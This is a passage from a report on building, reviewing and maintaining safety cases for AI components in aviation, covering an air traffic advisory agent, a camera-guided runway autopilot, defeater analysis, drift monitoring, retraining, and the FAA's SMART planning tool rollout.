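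The twin also leaves out some situations that matter in a real sector. Its data exclude emergencies and military and police aircraft, and it cannot yet simulate holding patterns or instructions that take effect later, such as a speed change at a certain point. The framework describes the evidence needed and is not a claim that the twin has passed. For operational use, the developers would add stricter limits, a search for failures, and measures of the worst errors instead of the average.

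### The argument for a supervised trial

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study from an online platform for assurance cases, describes how an agent might enter a trial in one London sector. The trial is a "plausible near-future scenario", and the agent is still in simulation. The case study assumes that the agent has passed Machine Basic Training, but no published result shows this. The strongest agent with published grades failed on safety.

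During the trial, the model stays fixed. The controller may accept, change or reject each recommendation and remains responsible for every instruction. A dedicated safety officer watches the trial, and the system records all advice and the controller's response. The top claim is that controllers, developers and regulators can understand the agent's behaviour well enough for their different jobs. Four lines of argument support it:

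- Developers can trace the agent's general behaviour to the parts of its reward, such as safety and staying on route.
- Explanations help controllers without overloading them.
- Monitors detect unfamiliar traffic or low confidence, and then call for closer supervision or a return to manual control.
- A board with clear rules can stop the trial, and investigators can reconstruct each decision from the records.

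The second line is the hardest to support. A useful explanation might be that aircraft A should turn left because B is closing from the right, and that no turn would be needed if B were 5 miles further away. The controller can check this quickly, but reading it takes attention away from other aircraft. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* warns that even an advisory tool can turn an active controller into a passive observer. A controller may also find an explanation convincing when the advice is wrong, so the provider would have to measure whether controllers reject more bad advice when they are given explanations.

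The third line has a similar weakness. A sudden fall in the agent's estimate of future reward could serve as a warning, but a low estimate may only mean a long detour, and an agent with the wrong priorities can estimate a high reward just before a dangerous event.

Even if people can understand the agent, the trial may not be safe. A safety case would also need to show that unsafe advice is rare, that results from the digital twin apply to the real sector, that controllers catch the unsafe advice that remains, and that the provider can stop the trial without creating a new hazard. The explanations mainly support the claim that controllers catch unsafe advice.

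### A product for any operator and a change at one site

A manufacturer of the runway system would be making a safety case for a product that any airline might buy, so the argument has to hold for every runway, crew and kind of weather that the approval allows. Even 200,000 pictures of one runway cannot support that argument. The manufacturer can narrow the approval, for example to dry runways in daylight, but then every airline has to receive and follow those limits.

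NATS would make its argument about a change at one site, so it could use traffic records from that sector, test the controllers who work there and agree procedures with the neighbouring sectors. It could also compare the trial with the way the sector works today. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes such comparisons among its types of argument, but cautions that existing human or automated systems were often never formally certified. Because the evidence would be local, a second control centre could reuse the structure of the argument but not its conclusion.

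This difference affects how each organisation can argue about whether people can recover from a failure. NATS can test its own controllers in a simulator with surprise failures. A manufacturer has to allow for the least experienced crew that may fly the aircraft, who may work for an airline that does not exist yet.

### If the pilot can no longer take over

Neither Paul and colleagues nor Project Bluebird has published a comparison of their arguments with and without human recovery, so the two comparisons below are this report's own analysis. Each changes one premise and keeps the rest of the published design.

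In the runway case, suppose first that a pilot can override the autopilot, and then that no pilot can.

| Claim | Effect of the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot will correct a drift | Falls | Nobody can take over |
| Announcing a disagreement protects the aircraft | Falls | Nobody can respond to the announcement |
| The failure is catastrophic and requires level A | Stands | The classification never relied on the pilot |
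| The requirements are complete (intent) | Needs stronger evidence | They must state what the aircraft does after every failure |
| The networks are accurate enough (correctness) | Needs stronger evidence | Nobody will make up for poor performance at night |
| Every failure condition has a mitigation (innocuity) | Needs stronger evidence | Errors shared by the three units now lead directly to an accident |
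| Other equipment can steer the aircraft to a stop | New | The aircraft needs a fallback that does not use the cameras |
| The fallback takes over in time | New | The aircraft may have only seconds before it leaves the runway |
| The system checks the conditions before touchdown | New | No pilot can decide to land elsewhere |

The announcement row is the most revealing because the mitigation implicitly relies on recovery that the published classification does not assume. The classification gives no credit for the pilot, but an announcement makes the aircraft safer only if somebody or something acts on it. In the version without a pilot, the requirement should specify what the flight management system does after the announcement.

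A simple fallback may be enough for some failures. The autopilot could hold the last reliable heading, using gyroscopes instead of cameras, while the aircraft brakes. From 50 metres per second, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared takes 500 metres. If the heading is wrong by half a degree (all illustrative numbers), the aircraft drifts

500 × sin 0.5° ≈ 4.4 metres,

which is acceptable on a wide runway if it starts near the centre. The same fallback might fail in a strong crosswind or after a tyre bursts, so the manufacturer would have to test those cases too.

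The evidence about shared errors has to become much stronger. Suppose that each network gives dangerously wrong answers on one landing in 1,000, and that 1% of these errors affect all three networks in the same way. The system would then cause one accident in 100,000 landings. The limit for a catastrophic failure is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing for two-hour flights, so this accident rate is 5,000 times the limit.

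The accident rate also depends on how often the aircraft uses the system. If the system steers only when a crew is incapacitated, and this happens on one landing in 100,000 (again illustrative), the accident rate falls to 10⁻¹⁰ per landing, which is within the limit. The same equipment could therefore be defensible as an emergency system but far too unreliable for routine flights without a pilot.

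### If the controller can no longer recover

Suppose the controller in the London trial still sits at the desk and speaks to the pilots, but cannot recognise and correct unsafe advice before aircraft lose separation.

| Claim | Effect of the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The controller will reject unsafe advice | Falls | The controller cannot recognise it in time |
| Explanations protect aircraft during the trial | Falls | They can still help developers and investigators |
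| An immediate return to manual control is safe | Falls | The controller needs time to take over the traffic |
| Recording and a fixed model support investigation | Stands | Neither depends on recovery |
| The agent is competent | Needs stronger evidence | A trainee-style pass does not give a rate of dangerous errors |
| The digital twin is accurate enough | Needs stronger evidence | Rare and extreme errors matter more than averages |
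| The board can stop the trial safely | Needs stronger evidence | Aircraft still need separating after the agent stops |
| A conventional program blocks unsafe advice | New | Something has to do the checking that the controller did |
| Aircraft stay apart if no further instruction comes | New | This gives the fallback and the controller time to take over |
| The fallback lasts until traffic is manageable | New | The sector cannot empty at once |

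The claim of competence needs the most additional evidence. A person who passes the basic course is still early in training and is not licensed to control traffic alone. The course's standard makes sense for students because qualified people will supervise them, so meeting it cannot justify using an agent whose errors nobody will catch.

Suppose, for illustration, that the provider can tolerate one unsafe recommendation in 10,000 and that the agent gives 60 recommendations an hour. By the rule of three, the provider needs about 30,000 independent recommendations without an unsafe one. That would take 500 hours, or 1,000 half-hour exercises, and Machine Basic Training has three. Many of the exercises would have to include the emergencies, holding patterns and military flights that the digital twin now leaves out.

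A conventional checking program could reduce this burden. Before the controller sees a recommendation, the program would check whether all aircraft would stay separated if nobody gave another instruction, and block the recommendation if they would not. Hawk and Falcon failed to meet this standard, called ensured separation, which becomes much more valuable when the controller cannot step in. The program would have to allow for uncertain climb rates, wind and pilots who respond slowly, and detect when the agent fails to make a recommendation that is needed.

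Under this premise, the evidence published so far does not justify starting a live trial in which controllers act on the agent's advice. Project Bluebird also plans a shadow trial, in which the digital twin follows live traffic. If controllers do not see the agent's recommendations, NATS could compare them with what the controllers did and count the unsafe ones without exposing any aircraft to them.

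## Reviewing the case and keeping it valid in service

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to enter service, so they may look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it isn't. A reviewer has to correct for this before approval. After approval, the operator has to notice when the evidence no longer fits the system or the way people use it.

### The Nimrod safety case

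On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely reached a hot-air duct, a danger that had existed for decades.

BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005, whose purpose was to find dangers of this kind. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting its safety. BAE Systems presented the task as complete although 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result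 without properly checking it.

Haddon-Cave's review is the main source for the criticism that safety cases can become paperwork that confirms what its authors already believe. He proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and understandable, and renaming them "risk cases" to remind authors to look for risks. This advice matters for AI components because templates such as AMLAS call for so many documents that a reviewer can easily mistake a full set for a sound argument.

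Independent review helps only if unsound safety cases fail it. Suppose that 70% of the safety cases a reviewer receives are sound, and that the reviewer approves 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones (illustrative numbers). The probability that an approved case is sound is

0.7 × 0.95 ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.73,

hardly better than before the review. If a stricter reviewer approves 90% of the sound cases and only 10% of the unsound ones, the probability rises to about 0.95. An authority could measure its reviewers by planting known faults in a practice case and counting how many they find.

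### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or its evidence insufficient. The search for defeaters is central to Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases. The team looks for defeaters to each claim and records them. It then has to refute each one with evidence, change the system or the claim, or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

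A reply to a defeater can have defeaters too. Suppose a manufacturer claims that pilots will see a No Entry sign that the taxiing alert misses. One defeater is that pilots may have stopped looking because they rely on the alert. The manufacturer replies with a simulator trial in which pilots still looked. But if those pilots had used the alert for only one day, the trial is weak evidence about pilots who have used it for a year. The manufacturer then needs to run a longer trial or stop claiming credit for pilots seeing the signs that the alert misses.

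For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched 20 years of research for published safety arguments with defeaters. They found many partial safety cases that did not mention defeaters. Their final sample was six arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. They sorted the defeaters into seven categories, including logical fallacies and problems with the operating context or the validity of evidence. The table pairs some of their drone examples with similar weaknesses in the systems described earlier.

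| Type of defeater | Drone example | Similar weakness with an AI component |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a part as the whole | The battery is new, so the flight will succeed | Each piece of collision avoidance advice is sensible, so the whole encounter is safe |
| Generalising from too little | Two one-minute flights are used to predict battery life over eight minutes | One successful emergency landing is taken to show reliability |
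| Monitoring | Interference stops the battery level from reaching the ground | Glare blinds the AI component and its monitor together |
| Training data | The data omit wind patterns around tall buildings | The data omit snowy runways in low sun |
| Poor measure | A wind limit ignores the age of the airframe | Average accuracy hides the errors in low sun |

The study covered only six arguments, so it can show that these defeaters occur but not how common they are. Gohar and colleagues also warn that a list based on past work may miss new kinds of risk. The list is best used as a checklist after the team has done its own search, so that the categories do not limit what people look for.

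Finding a defeater is of little use if nobody can later reconstruct why the team dismissed it. In a second study, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for recording a defeater. They arranged these on a card with six parts. A card for the taxiing alert might read as follows (the details are invented):

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Pilots may stop looking for signs because they rely on the alert |
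| When | Found during a simulator session with version 2 of the software |
| Who | Two airline pilots and a human factors specialist |
| Why it matters | The limit of one missed sign in 5,000 assumes that pilots also look |
| Where | All taxiing, but especially at unfamiliar airports |
| How to deal with it | Repeat the trial after six months of use, and withdraw the credit for pilots if they look less often |

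The team should also use the card to record objections it rejected, because a later change may make one of them valid. Gohar and colleagues require a reason and an estimate of severity for each defeater, partly because a team could otherwise fill its records with trivial objections that are easy to answer. They tried the cards in two case studies, which they regard as evidence of only initial feasibility, and have not yet run user studies. The cards are a sensible way to keep records, but there is no evidence so far that they make systems safer.

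### Questions for the reviewer

These questions target common ways in which safety cases fail. The first is the most important when human recovery is uncertain.

1. Which claims fail if nobody intervenes? The argument may rely on human recovery without saying so.
2. What result would have persuaded the authors that the system was unsafe? If they cannot name one, their tests may only have confirmed what they believed.
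3. Which defeater led to the biggest change? If none changed the design, the requirements or the conclusion, the search was probably superficial.
4. Which hazards and defeaters are still open? A summary can present unfinished work as complete, as happened with the Nimrod.
5. Which protections could one cause disable together? The authors may have multiplied probabilities that are not independent.
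6. Which claims rest on past success? The system, its use or its surroundings may have changed since then.
7. What would reopen the safety case, and who would notice? Without an answer, the case will go out of date.

To answer the first question, the reviewer can cross out every mention of a person in a copy of the argument and read what is left. Words such as "announce", "alert", "display" and "revert to manual" deserve special attention because they describe things that help only if somebody responds. One example is the announcement the runway alignment system makes when its cameras disagree.

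A number in the safety case can also depend on an unstated assumption that a person will recover from the failure. An analyst may have chosen a lower severity class because the crew would cope, or a tester may have counted a blank display as a safe result because the pilot would look outside. The reviewer should trace each assumption back to evidence about people. If there is none, the authors have to remove the credit for human recovery and recalculate everything that depended on it.

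### From background operation to action

An operator can introduce an AI component in stages, giving it more authority as the evidence grows. At first it runs in the background on live data without influencing the operation. Next it advises a person, and finally it acts by itself. The supervised trial proposed for London would be at the advice stage.

When a tool running in the background disagrees with the controller, the recording shows only what followed the controller's decision. If the controller turned an aircraft right and the tool would have turned it left, for example, somebody has to simulate the left turn to find out whether it was safe. Experienced controllers should judge the two options without knowing which came from the tool, since they might otherwise favour their colleague's choice.

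At the advice stage, the provider has to count all unsafe advice, including what controllers reject. Suppose a tool gives 10,000 recommendations, five of which are unsafe, and controllers reject four of the five. One unsafe instruction reaches an aircraft, but all five would at the action stage. A safety record that counted only the instructions that reached aircraft would therefore make the tool look five times safer than it would be without the controllers' checks.

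If controllers accept 99% of the advice, the advice may be good, or they may have stopped checking it. The provider can find out which by inserting wrong advice into simulator sessions and seeing whether controllers reject it.

The provider should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before the current one starts. These conditions should include a minimum number of recommendations, the weather and traffic the trial must cover, and a maximum number of unsafe outputs. A fixed number of days is a poor criterion, because a trial in a calm autumn provides little evidence of how the system will perform in summer thunderstorms. Moving the system from advising to acting also requires a new safety case, because it removes a person whom the earlier argument may have relied on to recover from a failure.

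### Indicators that reopen the case

Once the system is in service, the operator should track indicators of whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. Each indicator needs a threshold, and somebody must re-examine the argument when it is crossed. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Assumption | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses about four conflicts a month across the centre | Missed conflicts | 10 in a month |
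| Low sun affects 1% of encounters with signs | Sun angle at each sign | 2% in any month |
| The monitor triggers a needless handover every 28 hours | Handovers that were unnecessary | One every 14 hours over a month |
| Controllers reject unsafe advice | Response to wrong advice in simulators | Less than the share assumed |
| Every controller can handle 15 aircraft alone | Results of manual practice | Any result below 15 |

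A threshold has to balance false alarms against delay. If missed conflicts are independent and average four a month, a threshold of ten a month has about a 0.8% chance of being reached in any month, so a false alarm would occur roughly once in ten years. If the true rate doubles to eight a month, that chance rises to only 28%, and the provider would take three or four months, on average, to detect the change.

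Lowering the threshold to seven cuts the average delay to about a month and a half but causes a false alarm about every nine months. The provider could investigate at seven and reopen the safety case at ten. For a failure that nobody can correct, even one month is too long, so the provider has to watch for earlier signs, such as aircraft that pass closer than planned without losing separation.

Thresholds cover only changes that somebody foresaw. Gohar and colleagues point out that existing methods for continuous assurance rely on triggers set in advance and do not handle changes in context. The operator therefore also needs a full review at regular intervals and whenever the traffic, procedures or people change substantially.

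### Detecting drift

Drift can be a change in the inputs, for example when an airline moves flights to the evening, or a change in the right answer for the same inputs, for example when a new approach procedure makes aircraft slow down earlier. The operator can detect changed inputs by comparing them with the training data, but can detect a change in the right answer only by knowing what the right answer was.

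Finding errors in service is easy for a model that predicts landing times, because the aircraft lands a few minutes later and the operator can calculate the error. It is much harder for a camera system that overlooks other aircraft, because the system has no record of what it missed. The operator could compare its detections with radar tracks after the flight. For a system that detects No Entry signs, a map of the airport would show where it should have detected one.

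An average can hide drift in service just as it can hide errors in testing. Suppose the sign detector discussed earlier is used on more evening flights, and the share of its encounters in low sun rises from 1% to 3%. Its average miss rate per image goes from 5.55% to 6.65%, still below the limit of 10%. But the share of signs it misses altogether rises from about one in 150 to one in 50. The system already missed too many signs, and an operator who monitored only the average would not notice that it was getting worse.

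### Incident reports

In November 2004, while BAE Systems was still working on the Nimrod safety case, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave considered this a warning that should have led people to re-examine the dangers of hot ducts. An incident report helps a safety case only if somebody is responsible for asking which claims it affects.

A report about an AI component should include the model's version, its inputs and output, what the monitor did, and what the person saw and did. If the model is locked, investigators can reproduce the error by running the same inputs again. They should also collect reports of errors that people caught. In each case the person recovered, but the machine still failed in a way that might do harm on a busier day.

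Controllers do not report every missed conflict. If they report one in five (an illustrative share), four reports a month mean 20 misses. The provider can estimate the share by checking a random sample of recordings for unreported misses. It should do this before setting thresholds, because a rise in reports after a campaign to encourage reporting could otherwise look like a sudden decline in safety.

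### What to argue again after retraining

Retraining usually aims to correct known errors, but it changes many weights at once and can introduce new errors. Suppose the old model misses 50 objects in a test of 10,000 and the new one misses 40. If the old model detected 25 of those 40, retraining corrected 35 errors and introduced 25. The developer has to examine the new errors individually, since one may be more dangerous than all the errors that retraining corrected.

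| Part of the safety case | What retraining requires |
|---|---|
| Hazards and failure limits | Nothing new, if the function and its use are unchanged |
| Quality and coverage of the data | A new argument for all added or relabelled data |
| Accuracy and robustness | New tests on data that neither version has used |
| Proofs and stored corrections | Repetition, because they apply to one set of weights |
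| Version on the operational computer | New tests on that computer |
| Monitor | New tests against the new model's errors, though fixed physical limits still hold |
| Human recovery | New trials if the errors look different |
| Service record | A fresh count for the new version |

Teams can easily forget the row on human recovery. Controllers who have worked with a tool for a year may know that it is unreliable near thunderstorms and check it more carefully there. If the new version is reliable near thunderstorms but makes errors with slow climbs, they will be checking most carefully in the wrong place. They may also check less because the new version performs better on average.

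The operator can limit the effect of a bad update by installing it at one site first and keeping the previous version ready. If the new version fails, the operator can return to the previous one, whose safety case is still valid provided nothing else has changed.

### Why models are frozen before approval

Nearly all the evidence about a model applies to one set of weights. If the model kept learning in service, the version in flight would differ from the one that was tested. Each aircraft would also learn from different flights, so their models would diverge. For illustration, a fleet of 500 aircraft whose models changed once a day would produce 182,500 versions a year.

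The taxiing alert system would change faster than it could be tested. The calculation required about 15,000 sign encounters without a miss to support a limit of one missed sign in 5,000. An aircraft that makes four flights a day and passes two signs on each would take about five years to encounter that many signs, and by then the system would have changed more than 1,800 times.

People check the training data and labels before approval, but a model that kept learning in service would also have to learn from unchecked data, and might be trained on its own mistakes as if they were correct. It could become worse at handling rare conditions while it adapted to common ones, or learn from data that an attacker had supplied.

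A safety case for continued learning would need protections that hold whatever the model learns. The monitor and fallback would have to keep the aircraft safe for every possible output, and the system would need fixed limits on what could change. An automatic process would have to test each new version against a protected set of cases and restore the old one if it failed. Someone would also need to show that the tests remained independent after being used hundreds of times. This would in effect release a series of frozen models, which the developer could do more simply by collecting data from the whole fleet and retraining on the ground.

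### The FAA's SMART tool

The dispute over the FAA's AI-supported planning tool shows how difficult it is to judge a system whose safety argument is not public. The FAA began limited use of the tool, called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. Staff can then consider changing schedules and routes hours or days ahead, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*.

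FAA specialists in Washington review SMART's data and send recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities concerned. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), local managers then decide whether to act on them. SMART does not control aircraft, and controllers remain responsible for keeping them apart.

A week before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (quoted in Ryan, *Duffy*, 2026). In October, lawmakers asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards that SMART had to meet before nationwide use. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route control centres. Ryan noted in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) that the FAA's announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions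 about testing and training.

Critics have focused on the safety evidence and on controllers' involvement. Don Beyer, a member of Congress whose district includes one of the airports, said he had learned that controllers had not been consulted on the tool's design or trained to use it. He wanted the FAA to suspend the tool until controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests showed that it was safe (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). A later conversation with the head of the FAA eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). The controllers' union also says the FAA did not consult it on design, testing or implementation, according to *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (BigGo Finance, 2026).

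In October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause use of its new AI tool because they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). House Democrats also wanted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the FAA had assessed the risks (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they still had no substantive information proving that the tool had been properly validated before the expansion. They asked what would keep air traffic control working if the software failed, and raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). They requested an answer by 30 November.

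The FAA's published results are about efficiency. Pope reports that, by the agency's count, SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes by 10 November, which on average shortened each trip by 10 minutes and cut its fuel use by almost 80 gallons. These figures leave out how many recommendations SMART made, how many of those staff rejected, and whether any reroute overloaded another sector. Even if all 180 reroutes were trouble-free, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about one in 60 causes trouble. The savings must also be estimates, because nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original route. SMART's congestion forecasts are hard to check for the same reason, since the congestion never appears if staff reroute the traffic.

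The three rounds of human review help only if the reviewers can recognise bad advice. For illustration, if each round independently caught nine errors in ten, one error in 1,000 would get through. If the command centre and the local managers usually trusted the first review, closer to one in ten would. A safety case would need to show what information each group has besides SMART's output, and how often the group rejects deliberately wrong recommendations.

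On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a technical problem led the FAA to stop departures nationwide. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that the stop lasted more than four hours and that officials blamed ageing equipment. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor to the telecommunications failure because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That separation is a good reason to believe a SMART outage would not take down radar or radio, but it does not protect against a bad plan that people accept, such as one that sends too many aircraft around a storm through the same sector.

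People can almost certainly still do the task without SMART. The FAA managed traffic flows without it until September, and SMART's advice usually concerns events far enough ahead for staff to change the plan. If it failed today, delays would likely increase because controllers would limit traffic to what they could handle. The missing safety evidence is therefore less alarming than it would be for a tool that separates aircraft, but the FAA has given outsiders little information to check that conclusion, and it expanded the tool before 90 days had passed.

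The answer could change if airlines schedule more flights because SMART makes them manageable, if the FAA employs fewer planners, or if planners lose practice. The 22 centres would then depend on one tool, and an outage or a shared error could affect them all at once. The FAA could check for this dependence by running one centre without SMART on randomly chosen days, at normal traffic levels, and comparing delays and overloaded sectors with those on other days.
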